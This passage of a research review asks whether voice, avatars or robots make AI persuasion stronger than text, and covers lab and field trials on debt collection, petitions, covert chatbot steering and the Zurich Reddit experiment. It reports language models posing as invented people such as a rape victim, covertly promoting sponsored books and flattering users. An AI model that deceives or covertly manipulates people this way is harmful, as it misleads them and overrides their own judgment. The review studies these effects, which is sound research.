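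About half of the participants, 287 people, came back roughly two months later. Only the whale group still made reliably more low-packaging choices than the group without a conversation, and no group had reliably greener attitudes. The whale also didn't do reliably better than the other avatars. Some returning participants had repeated their assigned conversation in the meantime, so we can't tell from the whale group's remaining lead how long the effect of one conversation lasts.

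### Meeting an older self in text, voice or video

A trial with a different kind of persuader found much less difference between channels. Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Future You*, asked 92 Americans aged 18 to 40 about their lives and hopes. Anthropic's Claude 4 then wrote a life story for each person as they might be thirty years later, and talked with them as that older self. One group typed, a second heard the older self speak in a clone of their own voice, and a third also saw an artificially aged portrait of themselves, with its lips and face animated to match the speech. The comparison group talked to a neutral synthetic voice that didn't play their older self.

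The main outcome was how connected people felt to their future selves, which is an outlook rather than an opinion about a policy. A persuader might still want to change it, for instance to get someone to save for retirement.

| | Text | Voice | Moving avatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection to the future self, compared with the neutral voice | +0.60 | +0.76 | +0.74 |
| Vividness of the future self, compared with the neutral voice | +0.86 | +0.88 | +1.08 |
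| How realistic the conversation seemed | 5.71 | 5.55 | 5.41 |

All three versions strengthened people's connection to their future selves. The versions did not differ reliably in this effect or in how persuasive people rated the older self. Albrecht and colleagues conclude that the quality of the conversation matters more than the form it takes, and that expensive avatars aren't necessary.

They are right that text was enough to produce an effect. However, each group had only 23 people. By a standard approximation, a comparison between two such groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of

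2.8 × √(2/23) ≈ 0.83 standard deviations,

although adjusting for people's starting scores improves on this somewhat. The advantage of video over text in the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues was about 0.1 standard deviations. A trial of this size would almost certainly miss an effect that small, and would probably miss one several times larger.

The text group also saw the aged portrait of themselves beside the chat. The trial therefore compared a still portrait with typed words, a still portrait with a voice, and a moving portrait with a voice. The text and avatar conditions differed less than their labels suggest.

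The two trials are compatible. The avatars in the whale trial may have helped because the conversations otherwise had little substance, while the older selves in *Future You* drew on the participant's own family, career and regrets in every channel. Material that personal might hold people's attention without a voice. But the trials measured different things, and the smaller one doesn't rule out a modest advantage for speech.

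### Voices with and without a text comparison

The cleanest evidence on voice alone comes from *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (2025), an Amsterdam study. A program recommended a camera to 212 people by text, in a standard synthetic voice, or in a voice whose intonation fitted what the listener already knew. For example, if someone asks which camera is the lightest, a natural speaker stresses the camera's name in the answer because that is the new information. A standard synthetic voice may stress the wrong word. The voice with fitted intonation gave people a better opinion of the brand than text did, apparently because it seemed more human and personal.

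Earlier comparisons of voice and text agents produced mixed results, possibly because the speech synthesis was poor. If so, older trials would underestimate how persuasive current voices can be. But opinions of a camera brand are easy to change, and we can't tell from this result whether a good voice would help to change a political view or sell the camera.

Lim, Schmälzle and Bente (2024), in *Artificial social influence via human-embodied AI agent interaction in immersive virtual reality*, gave an AI health coach a virtual body as well as a voice. Forty people put on a headset and talked with the coach, which was run by GPT-4, sat in a virtual living room and followed them with its eyes. Another 20 typed to a coach with the same instructions. On a scale from 1 to 5, the virtual reality group reported a stronger sense of sharing a place with the coach (3.49 against 2.58) and more social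 presence (3.16 against 2.81).

Afterwards the researchers offered everyone a snack and noted whether they took a healthy one. This could have shown whether the virtual body changed behaviour, but Lim and colleagues analysed the snack choices only within the virtual reality groups, to see whether it mattered if the coach and participant were the same gender. The trial is therefore good evidence that a simulated body increases social presence, but it provides no evidence that a simulated body increases persuasion. The researchers nevertheless describe embodiment as a crucial factor in AI's influence on behaviour.

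Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) included a small audio group in their mostly text-based study, *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. Twenty-four people spoke with GPT-5 about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid", and moved further towards the model's side than people who had discussed an unrelated topic. They could also read the arguments in a transcript as they talked. The audio group was too small to show whether speech was more or less persuasive than text.

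Two larger experiments had no text group. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) studied 616 people in the UK. Most of them spoke with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The model had instructions to hold a position but not to persuade. A comparison group recorded their own views without talking to an AI. On a 0-to-10 scale, the model moved people by 0.96 points when it held that feminism had not gone far enough, and by 0.38 points when it held that feminism had gone too far. With no assigned position, it moved them 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

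So models can change opinions by voice, but this trial doesn't show whether they would have done better or worse in writing. It also casts some doubt on the idea that a warm manner persuades. Frantzi and colleagues used another AI model to search the transcripts for flattery and reluctance to challenge the user, and found this behaviour in about 87% to 98% of conversations, depending on the group. People whose conversations included it felt that the model agreed with them more and rated it as more persuasive, but their opinions did not change any more than other people's. This matches the result for human canvassers who listened well. The evidence on flattery is only a correlation, and conversations without flattery were rare.

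In an experiment at Brigham Young University, 4,300 people spoke by telephone with AI agents that argued about political topics. *The Sound of Persuasion* compares agents that had the same instructions but a male-sounding or a female-sounding voice. On average the two were equally persuasive, but the female-sounding voices were less persuasive when they took positions that clashed with gender stereotypes. A voice can therefore make an AI less persuasive by exposing it to listeners' gender prejudices, which a text model can avoid by giving no hint of a gender.

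### An AI voice against a human voice

All of these trials compare artificial persuaders with each other or with no persuader. In 2024 OpenAI compared a speaking AI with a speaking human, a comparison missing from the text contests. The *GPT-4o System Card* describes the test, in which more than 3,800 Americans heard a recorded political message or had a live spoken conversation. DT Next reported that the AI's recordings shifted opinion 78% as much as the human recordings did, and its conversations 65% as much as conversations with a person. Very little of either AI effect remained a week later.

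OpenAI also compared GPT-4o's articles and chats with articles by professional writers. The AI was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons, but not overall. OpenAI rated the risk of persuasion as low for voice and barely medium for text.

The 65% figure is the closest we have to evidence that a human voice is more persuasive than an artificial one in live conversation, but it is now mostly of historical interest because text models and voice systems have both improved a good deal since then. GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, can listen and speak at the same time, so it copes better with interruptions and murmurs of agreement. According to De Jaegher and Di Paolo's theory, this kind of timing should matter, but OpenAI's 2024 test came too early to measure its effect.

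Newer evaluations of this kind are hard to find. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, which governs its safety tests before a release. The UK AI Security Institute took part in the large 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, but those used text. It is therefore unknown how persuasive a current AI voice would be on the telephone compared with a skilled human.

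### Adding a face also changes the conversation

Hamada and Gu (2026), in *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI*, built a tool that adds a moving avatar to a commercial voice service without changing the voice or how the service produces its replies. Researchers can use it to separate the effect of the face from that of the voice, which wasn't possible in the whale trial. But if people open up more to a face, they will say different things, and the AI will answer differently. Even a trial that adds only a face therefore measures the total effect of adding it, including any change in what the person and the AI talked about.

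*Future You* shows that the topics of conversation can change a good deal with the medium. In text, 53% of messages were about careers and business. Reflections on life and the future made up 19% of messages in text, 26% in voice and 31% with the avatar. If the avatar had been more persuasive, the reason could have been its face or the more personal conversations.

Hamada and Gu suggest measuring the face's own contribution by giving everyone the same words, for example as a recording, as Wittenberg and colleagues did with human speakers. But then nobody can answer back, and the ability to answer is one of the things that might make a face useful. A company deciding whether to pay for an avatar needs to know the total effect, while someone testing whether persuasion depends on seeing a face needs to know the face's own contribution.

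A thorough trial would give one language model the same facts and assign people to text, voice alone, voice with a still picture, or voice with a moving face. It would also need many people. In the whale trial, with about 95 people per group, a comparison of two groups had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.41 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.1 with the same reliability takes

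2 × (2.8 / 0.1)² ≈ 1,570 people per group,

or more than 6,000 for the four groups. Online experiments with text have been that large, so it is feasible.

### What a voice costs in speed

A voice adds social cues, but it may also reduce the number of claims a model can convey per minute, because listening is slower than reading. Marc Brysbaert (2019) pooled studies of reading speed and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at about 238 words per minute, compared with about 150 for speech. At those speeds, a text model's typical reply of 294 words would take a little over a minute to read and about two minutes to hear.

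How much less an AI can say aloud than in text depends on how much the listener contributes, because people speak faster than they type. In a ten-minute conversation, for example, the listener might type 40 words per minute, read 240, and speak or hear 150.

| The listener contributes | Words the AI can deliver in text | Words the AI can deliver by voice |
|---|---|---|
| 40 words | 2,160 | 1,460 |
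| 150 words | 1,500 | 1,350 |

With a quiet listener, text carries about 1.5 times as many words as voice, a little over half a doubling. If the number of claims rises with the number of words, and each doubling adds about 1.5 points as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' contests, voice would be about 0.8 points less persuasive on a 0–100 scale. Social cues would have to add that much for voice to match text. With a talkative listener, the gap almost disappears.

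Real voice systems may lose more than this, because their designers keep replies short. People tolerate long messages on a screen because they can skim them, but few would listen to a two-minute monologue over the phone. Frantzi and colleagues limited GPT-4o to 125 tokens per reply, or roughly 95 words, about a third of what the text models wrote without a limit. Both sides together spoke about 1,310 words in ten minutes.

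Listeners may also take in less than readers do. Shelly Chaiken and Alice Eagly (1976) gave students a message that was either easy or hard to understand, in writing, on audiotape or on videotape. The hard message was more persuasive in writing, where students also understood it better. The easy message was most persuasive on video. A reply packed with statistics is closer to the hard message, so a model that reads its best text aloud could lose much of its advantage. It might do better with fewer and simpler points, but would then depend more on its voice.

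Showing a transcript alongside the speech, as Moore and colleagues did, might combine the advantages of voice and text, because the listener can hear the tone and still reread a figure. Phones and laptops can already do this easily, so voice and text are less of an either-or choice than the trials suggest.

Speed may matter less when a persuader wants action rather than a changed opinion. In one experiment in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the versions of an AI that people said they learned most from also tended to change attitudes most (a correlation of 0.85), but they were not better at getting people to act (−0.16). Instructions to supply information about the issue were among the best for changing attitudes and the worst for getting people to sign a petition.

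If information does little to prompt action, a voice that conveys less of it loses little of its ability to get people to act. Social cues might then matter more when a model asks people to do something than when it tries to change their opinions, as seems to be the case for human persuaders. The whale trial only partly supports this idea. The avatar of an ordinary woman changed people's choices without changing their attitudes, but none of the avatars increased pledges to charity.

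### Faces that are almost human, and the appeal of something new

The roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970 that people like robots more as the robots become more human-like, until they are almost human and begin to seem eerie. He called this dip in liking the uncanny valley. An AI with an almost human face could therefore be less persuasive than one with no face.

Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn tried to avoid eeriness by giving their avatars soft, cartoon-like features, but they didn't measure whether anyone found them eerie. Albrecht and colleagues instead animated a realistic portrait. Of their three versions of the older self, the avatar had the lowest average rating for realism, below plain text, though the gap was small. They cite earlier work in which avatars with a participant's own face seemed eerier than avatars with a stranger's face or a voice alone. A lifelike copy of oneself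 at sixty may therefore be especially likely to seem eerie. Eeriness also depends on the quality of the animation, which is improving quickly, so any disadvantage measured in 2025 may not last.

Novelty could distort the results in the other direction. Few participants in the shampoo trial had talked to a beluga whale avatar before, and they may have paid more attention than they would by the tenth conversation. Most of these experiments measure a single conversation of five to ten minutes, when novelty is greatest. A four-week trial of companion chatbots found that the early benefits of voice faded with heavier use. The novelty explanation has limits, because the avatars in the shampoo trial varied in strangeness and the ordinary woman still beat the chatbot. But any talking avatar may have been newer to people than a text chatbot, which was familiar by 2026.

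### Robots in the same room

A robot is the only artificial persuader that can be in the same room as the listener. Most research on persuasive robots predates today's language models and used robots that followed scripts or a hidden operator's instructions. This made the robots poor at conversation, but it let researchers keep the content the same when testing the effect of a body.

Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues (2011) had people move books together with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a live video feed. People greeted the robot and cooperated with it in both cases, but they were more likely to follow its signal to put a pile of books in a rubbish bin if it was in the room. They also kept a more respectful distance from it when it was there. Adding depth to the video did not remove the difference. Human strangers have a similar advantage when they ask for favours in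 person.

Jamy Li (2015) surveyed 33 experiments that compared robots in the room with robots on a screen or with animated characters. Physically present robots were generally more persuasive, and people judged them more favourably. People responded in much the same way to robots on a screen and to animated characters, so physical presence seems to matter more than having a mechanical body. Li counted how many results went each way and did not pool effect sizes, so the survey doesn't show how large the advantage is. It also compared physically present robots with characters on a screen, not with text.

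Gestures can help too. Vijay Chidambaram, Yueh-Hsuan Chiang and Bilge Mutlu (2012) asked 32 people to rank items by their usefulness for surviving in the desert, with suggestions from a robot. People followed the suggestions more often when the robot used gaze, gestures and physical closeness than when it used only an expressive voice. This differs from the pattern for human speakers, where most of the benefit seems to come from the voice, but the study was small and tested only advice about a game.

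Cory Kidd and Cynthia Breazeal (2008) gave each dieter a small robot, a computer running similar conversations, or a paper diary to record what they ate and how much they exercised. People with the robot kept records for longer than people with the computer, and nearly twice as long as people with paper, but they did not lose reliably more weight. The robot's body helped hold their attention over several weeks, but it is less clear that it made the advice more convincing.

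Curiosity about robots also wears off. Takayuki Kanda and colleagues (2004) put English-speaking robots in a Japanese primary school for about two weeks. Children crowded around them at first, but most interacted with them much less in the second week. Bainbridge and colleagues tested people in single sessions, so their results may partly reflect the same early excitement.

Putting a language model into a robot brings its own difficulties. In *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction*, Callie Kim, Christine Lee and Bilge Mutlu (2024) had 32 people work through tasks, including a negotiation, with a language model in a social robot, in a voice agent and in a text window. The robot was good at building a connection and at helping people think through a decision, but it was worse at conveying logical content, and it made some people anxious. Because the robot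 had a body, people also expected more gesturing from it than from the other versions.

Kim and colleagues did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. No trial seems to have measured this while presenting the same facts from the same model through a text window, a loudspeaker, an avatar and a robot. The older experiments suggest that the robot would be most persuasive when it asked people to do something on the spot. If an argument depends on many facts, a robot would deliver it as slowly as any other voice, and its hands might distract listeners.

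## Field trials and requests that cost the listener something

Most experiments so far paid people to listen and then asked only for an opinion. Outside a survey, people can hang up, ignore a message or refuse to pay. In the largest trial of a request that people would rather refuse, human callers did much better than AI callers. Text-only models have since persuaded many people to sign petitions and choose particular products, but campaigns have had little success starting conversations with people who didn't ask for one.

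### Collecting late loans by telephone

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a Chinese online lender that used both human and AI callers to collect late payments. Both told borrowers what they owed, warned them about the consequences of not paying and tried to get a promise to pay. The human callers did better, but a visible body can't explain their advantage because borrowers couldn't see either kind of caller.

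The AI caller was old technology. The lender introduced it in 2018, and the study covers debts that entered collection between April 2021 and late 2022, just before most people had heard of ChatGPT. Borrowers could easily tell that its voice was a machine's. It sorted each answer into one of seven categories and replied from a script. If a borrower shouted or complained, it usually ended the call.

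Choi and colleagues made two comparisons. The first, a regression discontinuity design, uses a company rule that left debts to the AI when borrowers had 300 yuan (about $42) or less of the loan left to repay. Human callers took over larger debts by the sixth day. Someone with 299 yuan left is probably much like someone with 301, so a sudden jump in repayment at 300 yuan is likely due to the caller.

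The second comparison is a randomised experiment with 147,424 larger debts. For half of them, the AI made the first four days of calls (days 2 to 5) and humans then took over. Humans handled the other half throughout. The table shows the share of the overdue amount that the lender had collected, with a small deduction for money that arrived late.

| Days after the due date | Just under 300 yuan: AI | Just over 300 yuan: humans by day 6 | Randomised: AI, then humans | Randomised: always humans |
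|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.8% | 20.6% | 18.0% | 26.8% |
| 5 | 41.8% | 46.8% | 38.9% | 51.0% |
| 10 | 58.1% | 65.8% | 61.2% | 63.5% |
| 30 | 73.3% | 82.4% | 73.4% | 74.1% |
| 360 | 82.8% | 87.5% | 80.2% | 80.9% |

In the randomised experiment, humans were 12 points ahead of the AI by day 5. Most of that gap closed within days after humans took over the AI's cases, but 0.7 points remained a year later. Among small debts that stayed with the AI, the gap reached 9 points after a month and was still almost 5 points after a year.

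For the first few days, the randomised figures are more reliable than the comparison of debts just above and just below 300 yuan. On day 2, the AI was still handling about 80% of the debts just above that threshold, so humans were handling only about a fifth of them, and none of those just below. If human callers alone caused the 3.8-point gap between the two groups, they would have to add 3.8 / 0.2 = 19 points per debt, about twice the effect in the randomised experiment. The two groups may therefore also differ slightly in some other way.

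Borrowers whom the AI had called first were also more likely to miss later payments. Of those with another payment due, 62.7% missed the next one, compared with 60.4% of those whom only humans had called. The gap was still 1.3 points at the twelfth payment. Choi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the AI calls lastingly alienated borrowers from the company, and suggest that contact with an AI may be uniquely damaging. To check this, they looked at two other kinds of less effective call, those made at weekends and those made by inexperienced staff. The early shortfall from these calls disappeared within days.

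This check is weaker than it looks. The AI's shortfall shrank from 12.1 points to 0.7, so about 6% of it lasted. Weekend calls produced a shortfall of at most 1.7 points. If the same share lasted, it would be 0.1 points, too small for the study to detect. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a human caller as ineffective as the AI might do the same long-term damage. The company also assigned most borrowers who fell behind again to the same kind of first caller. The later missed payments may result from repeated AI calls, or from borrowers learning that a late payment only brings a call from a machine, rather than from resentment about the first four days.

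### Do promises to a machine bind less?

Choi and colleagues think the AI did poorly partly because people feel less bound by a promise to a machine. The first call each borrower answered on day 2 lasted 47 seconds on average with a human and 28 with the AI, although borrowers were about equally likely to hang up on either within ten seconds.

| | AI caller | Human caller |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who promised to pay | 44% | 65% |
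| Paid the same day, after promising | 34% | 54% |
| Paid the same day, without promising | 22% | 28% |
| Paid the same day, all borrowers | 27% | 45% |

The number of promises matters less than whether people kept them. If 65% of the AI's borrowers had promised, but had kept their promises no more often than before, same-day payment would have been

(0.65 × 34%) + (0.35 × 22%) ≈ 30%,

only 3 points higher than it was. If the AI had received no extra promises but borrowers had kept them as often as promises to humans, the figure would have been

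(0.44 × 54%) + (0.56 × 22%) ≈ 36%.

So weaker promises could account for about half of the 18-point gap. But borrowers weren't randomly assigned to make promises, and the human callers may have persuaded borrowers who were more able to pay. The AI also recorded some promises that borrowers hadn't made. A research assistant read 100 transcripts that the AI had marked as containing promises and found promises in only 84. Correcting for this would raise the AI's 34% to about 37%, which leaves most of the difference.

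Reminders are a more serious rival explanation. When human callers followed up a promise on the same day, they typically did so after about an hour and a half, while the AI took more than three and a half hours. In the first 15 minutes after a call, borrowers who had promised the AI paid slightly more often than those who had promised a human (6.3% against 5.6%). The humans' lead emerged over the following hours, as one would expect if the second call prompted some of the payments. From differences among human callers, Choi and colleagues estimate that the timing of calls and follow-ups explains about 3 of the 8.8 points by which the AI trailed on day 2. The rest could reflect a weaker sense of obligation, but also a human's greater ability to answer an unexpected excuse.

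Human callers could also put more pressure on borrowers through the "emergency contacts" they had named, usually parents or colleagues. By day 4, human callers had rung these contacts more often than the AI had. In April 2022 the lender stopped making any such calls before day 5. The AI's shortfall through day 4 was 13.3 points before the change and 9.4 points after it, so this pressure may explain some of the gap but not most of it.

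A survey experiment gives some support to the idea that people feel less obliged to a machine. Goetze, Clajus and Stricker (2026), in *AI in Debt Collection*, had 3,514 Europeans read a telephone conversation about an unpaid bill, with either a human or an AI as the collector. On a scale from 1 to 5, readers of the human version felt more judged (2.40 against 2.09), rated the collector as more empathetic (4.08 against 3.97) and were slightly more inclined to return a favour (3.91 against 3.85). Both groups trusted the information equally. The result makes it plausible that shame helps human collectors, but it doesn't show that shame makes people pay, because these readers owed nothing. Two of the three researchers also work for a debt-collection firm.

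A borrower can feel obliged to someone without seeing or hearing them. Dean Karlan and colleagues (2015) sent text-message reminders to people with small loans, and the reminders improved repayment only when they named the bank employee who had dealt with the borrower before. A caller's voice may also help, since Christine Laudenbach and Stephan Siegel found that bank staff with more likeable voices were especially good at getting late borrowers to pay. The AI caller had neither an existing relationship with the borrower nor a convincing voice. A current voice model would sound convincing but would still lack the relationship.

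Improving the script and speech recognition helped only a little. Between the first and fourth versions in the study, the amount the AI collected by day 5 rose by 3 points, a quarter of the average gap. Those upgrades mainly helped the AI understand borrowers, and are a poor guide to what a language model could do on the same calls. Even the old system could be worth using for small debts, because its calls cost almost nothing. Once Choi and colleagues subtracted callers' pay, the difference between AI and humans for debts around the 300-yuan threshold was no longer statistically significant after about eight months.

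### An attractive offer, and a machine that admits what it is

Xueming Luo and colleagues (2019) tested AI callers on a more welcome request. The callers offered existing borrowers a loan renewal on attractive terms. AI callers that didn't reveal they were AI sold as many renewals as proficient human callers did. When the AI disclosed this at the start of the call, its success rate fell by 80%, and customers rated it as less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

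The voice was the same with and without the disclosure, so the loss came from what customers believed about the caller. Tomaino, by contrast, found that people changed their minds more when they thought they were talking to an AI. Both results could be right. If people see no point in arguing with a machine, they resist its arguments less, but they may also see no harm in hanging up on it. A caller selling a loan needs people to stay on the line, while Tomaino's participants had already agreed to a conversation.

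Damon Binder argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* (2026) that the easiest way to get people to do something is to find an action that benefits them and show them the evidence. If so, the success of an attractive offer is unsurprising. An AI that was exceptionally good at finding such actions could be exceptionally persuasive without deception or charm, and it would need knowledge of people's circumstances more than a body. The argument is weaker when the persuader and the listener want opposite things, which is the case Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about.

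In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had about 2,000 people choose an e-book to keep, using either a search engine or a language model. They secretly chose a fifth of the books to be sponsored. When the model was told to promote those books, 61% of people chose one, compared with 22% when the search engine displayed them prominently. Most people didn't notice the steering, and labelling the books as sponsored did not reliably reduce its effect.

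The search engine's 22% is close to the 20% expected by chance, so prominent placement had almost no effect, while conversation tripled the rate. But nobody paid for the book, and people who were persuaded risked at most a less enjoyable read. The study also compared the model with a search page, not with a human bookseller, who might have steered customers just as well. It does show that a text-only model can change what people choose when they come to it for advice.

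### Petitions, donations and people who already agree

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (April 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK. Models including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 chatted with people by text for about seven minutes and asked them to sign one of eight real petitions, on topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website, enter their name and email address, and accept emails from the organisation behind the petition, and they could give up at any point. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

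In the first experiment, the conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, which tested strategies designed to prompt action, they raised it by 19.7 points. The conversations in the first experiment also led people to give the organisation about 8 pence more of their bonus on average, and made them 11.3 points more likely to let it keep the money when they could switch to another charity. The conversations had less effect on a more tedious task. When people could raise money by clicking up to 100 times, those who had talked to the AI about the petition made only 2.3 more clicks, and that result depended on a single petition about child poverty.

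Versions of the AI that changed opinions more were not reliably better at getting signatures. The correlation between the two effects (0 means unrelated, 1 means they rose together perfectly) was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight in the second. These figures are imprecise because there were so few versions. With eight versions, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so the second experiment could easily have missed a moderate link.

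Supplying information about the issue, which worked so well for changing opinions, raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of any strategy. Helping people plan when and how to act raised it by 21.2 points, and asking for a small commitment before a larger one raised it by 20.6. A model that could combine all the strategies raised it the most, by 23.7 points. These differences are small compared with the effect of having any persuasive conversation at all, and the researchers suggest that getting people to engage matters more than choosing the right technique.

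The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, but increased signing mainly among people who had. Someone who already favours nuclear disarmament needs a reason to spend two minutes on it now rather than more facts about it. The difference between changing opinions and prompting action also helps explain why canvassers often get people to vote without changing whom they vote for.

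Human persuaders benefit from being present when they ask for a favour, but these results show that a text-only model can also prompt action. The researchers compared their results with earlier petition experiments, including some with face-to-face canvassing, and found that the AI's effects were similar or often larger. Those experiments used different petitions and different people, many of whom weren't paid to pay attention, so the comparison doesn't show that AI would beat a canvasser with the same petition and the same people. Signing a petition is also a far smaller sacrifice than repaying a debt, as is giving away part of a £1 bonus, the action on which Claude beat professional fundraisers.

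### Getting people into the conversation

A campaign that wants to use a chatbot has to get people to talk to it. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that when an American campaign tried AI canvassing by text message before the 2026 midterm elections, 1.7% of the voters it contacted replied. Between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about 17 to 34 of every 10,000 voters contacted.

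*AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in *Science*, reports an even lower figure, with only 73 of 8,000 people (0.9%) willing to talk about politics with an AI. The figure is second-hand, and its meaning depends on how the invitation reached people, since anyone who never opened a message didn't refuse to talk. People might be just as reluctant to discuss politics with a human stranger, so the figure also needs to be compared with the response to that invitation.

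Reluctance to talk to an AI in particular is harder to find. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to consider a description of a campaign's outreach. They varied whether a human or an AI would make contact, and whether the aim was to inform or persuade. In both countries, people judged the AI approach to be less acceptable, less beneficial and more threatening to their freedom to make up their own minds. They also trusted the organisation less and were more inclined to avoid future contact from campaigns. But Jungherr and Rauchfleisch did not find that AI contact consistently made people less willing to take part.

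This suggests that the main harm to a campaign might be to its reputation rather than its reply rate. Participants only imagined being approached, though, and might respond differently to a real approach. The descriptions also stated that an AI was involved, which anyone who wants to avoid the penalty has a reason to hide.

The effect of a campaign across everyone it targets is roughly the share who take part multiplied by the effect on those who do. Suppose that a conversation wins over 21 in every 100 people who have one. If 1.7% of the targeted voters have the conversation, the effect across all of them is

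0.017 × 21 ≈ 0.36 percentage points.

Making the AI twice as persuasive would raise this to about 0.7 points. Getting 10% of people to talk, with no improvement in persuasion, would raise it to 2.1.

Being physically present could help a good deal in starting conversations. The Miami canvassers reached 501 of the 1,825 voters in their experiment, or 27%, about 16 times the share who replied to the campaign's texts. At those rates, a doorstep conversation could be one sixteenth as persuasive as a text conversation and still achieve as much per targeted voter. However, the Miami voters had already agreed to answer surveys, which probably made them easier to reach than a list of strangers. A chatbot can also text a million people at once, far more than a canvasser can visit in an evening.

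### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

A company that owns a popular chatbot could have it argue for a view whenever the subject came up in ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) tested this in a field experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. A third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

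| | Effect on attitudes, in standard deviations | Effect on a yes-or-no question about the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

One conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot had more than ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion. Because both groups came from the same experiment, unusually stubborn participants can't explain the weak covert effect. The lack of a body can't explain it either, since the openly persuasive chatbot had none. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations.

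The most obvious explanation is that few people chat about economic policy while asking for recipes or help with an email. A covert argument also has to be mild enough to fit the conversation. Timing may have contributed, because the open conversation came at the end and its effect had less time to fade. When people ask a chatbot for help with a choice, such as which book or mortgage to pick, they bring up the subject themselves, which is why the e-book experiment found such a large effect from covert steering.

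### The Reddit experiment

In late 2024 and early 2025, University of Zurich researchers used language models to post more than a thousand comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. Users who change their minds award a "delta" to the commenter who persuaded them. The people on the forum didn't know they were in an experiment. Linch reports that the AI accounts placed at the 98th percentile of the forum's users. In their draft, the researchers reported a success rate between three and six times the human rate.

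To win people over, the models wrote as invented people, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it was over, and objected that the researchers had manipulated people without their consent and broken a rule against undisclosed AI comments. The researchers replied that they had checked each comment for harmful content and that the question was important enough to justify breaking the rule. Reddit called the experiment morally and legally wrong, the university issued the lead researcher a warning, and the team decided not to publish.

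This result is weaker evidence than a randomised contest would give. Whether a commenter earns a delta can depend on which posts they pick and how early they reply, and an AI that never gets bored may do better at both. Giving a delta is also a public courtesy that requires no sacrifice. But in an OpenAI test that used arguments from the same forum, paid raters had placed GPT-4o at only about the 78th percentile, so in this case the effect seems to have been larger outside the laboratory than inside it. Linch thinks the deception makes the experiment more realistic, because people who want to use AI to do harm will not follow ethical rules.

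The invented lives bear on the question about bodies because a human witness is convincing partly for having been there, and forum readers can't check that. A model that falsely claims to have suffered something can gain the credibility of people who really have. Such lies would be harder to sustain face to face, which benefits the listener more than the persuader.

### Why have elections not shown the effect?

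Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive as the laboratory results suggest, its effects should be visible outside the laboratory by now. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the 2026 midterms. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending and lost heavily. Polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points, whereas a late swing towards the side with more AI would have made the polls underestimate the Republicans. Covert influence campaigns have done no better. OpenAI's first report on foreign operations that used its models covered five of them. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

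Some of this evidence is weak. The laboratory effects come mostly from long conversations, so advertisements made with AI are a poor test of them. Parties also lose elections for many reasons, and nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements. The influence operations in OpenAI's report date from 2024 or earlier. Tadepalli also asks whether anyone has seen AI persuasion work online, but successful covert persuasion would be hard to see. Users of r/ChangeMyView gave deltas to AI accounts for months without realising it.

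The lack of a visible swing in elections doesn't contradict the laboratory results either. If texting voters moves the targeted group by about a third of a point, as in the calculation above, the shift is too small for any poll to detect. A very persuasive AI that almost nobody talks to would also have much the same effect on an election as a weak one that everyone talks to. Kalla's experiment is better evidence, because the same kind of system persuaded people strongly in one setting and barely at all in another.

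Tadepalli attributes the gap mainly to the laboratory, where persuasion is easier because participants volunteer their attention, may not hold their views very strongly, and treat the AI as a trustworthy source by default. Simon also sees attention as a major difficulty, but cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading a voter with a language model would cost $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. On that estimate, scarce attention makes AI persuasion expensive but doesn't remove its advantage, because human campaigners also have to pay to reach people.

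Linch rates current AI between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, even though it has beaten professionals in experiments. Linch's disagreement with those experiments is partly about the definition of persuasion. Linch includes winning attention, so an AI that is excellent in conversation but rarely gets one rates lower. They also disagree on substance, about whether missing effects show a lack of ability. Linch accepts that experiments may not show the most a model can do, partly because ethical rules prevent researchers from testing deception, and gives the Reddit experiment as an example.

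### Which of these obstacles a body would remove

These explanations for weak effects outside the laboratory are often lumped together, but only some of them have anything to do with bodies.

| Obstacle | What could remove it | Would a body help? |
|---|---|---|
| People ignore the message | A visit, or a chatbot they already use | Yes, on the doorstep |
| The subject rarely comes up | A user who asks for advice about it | No |
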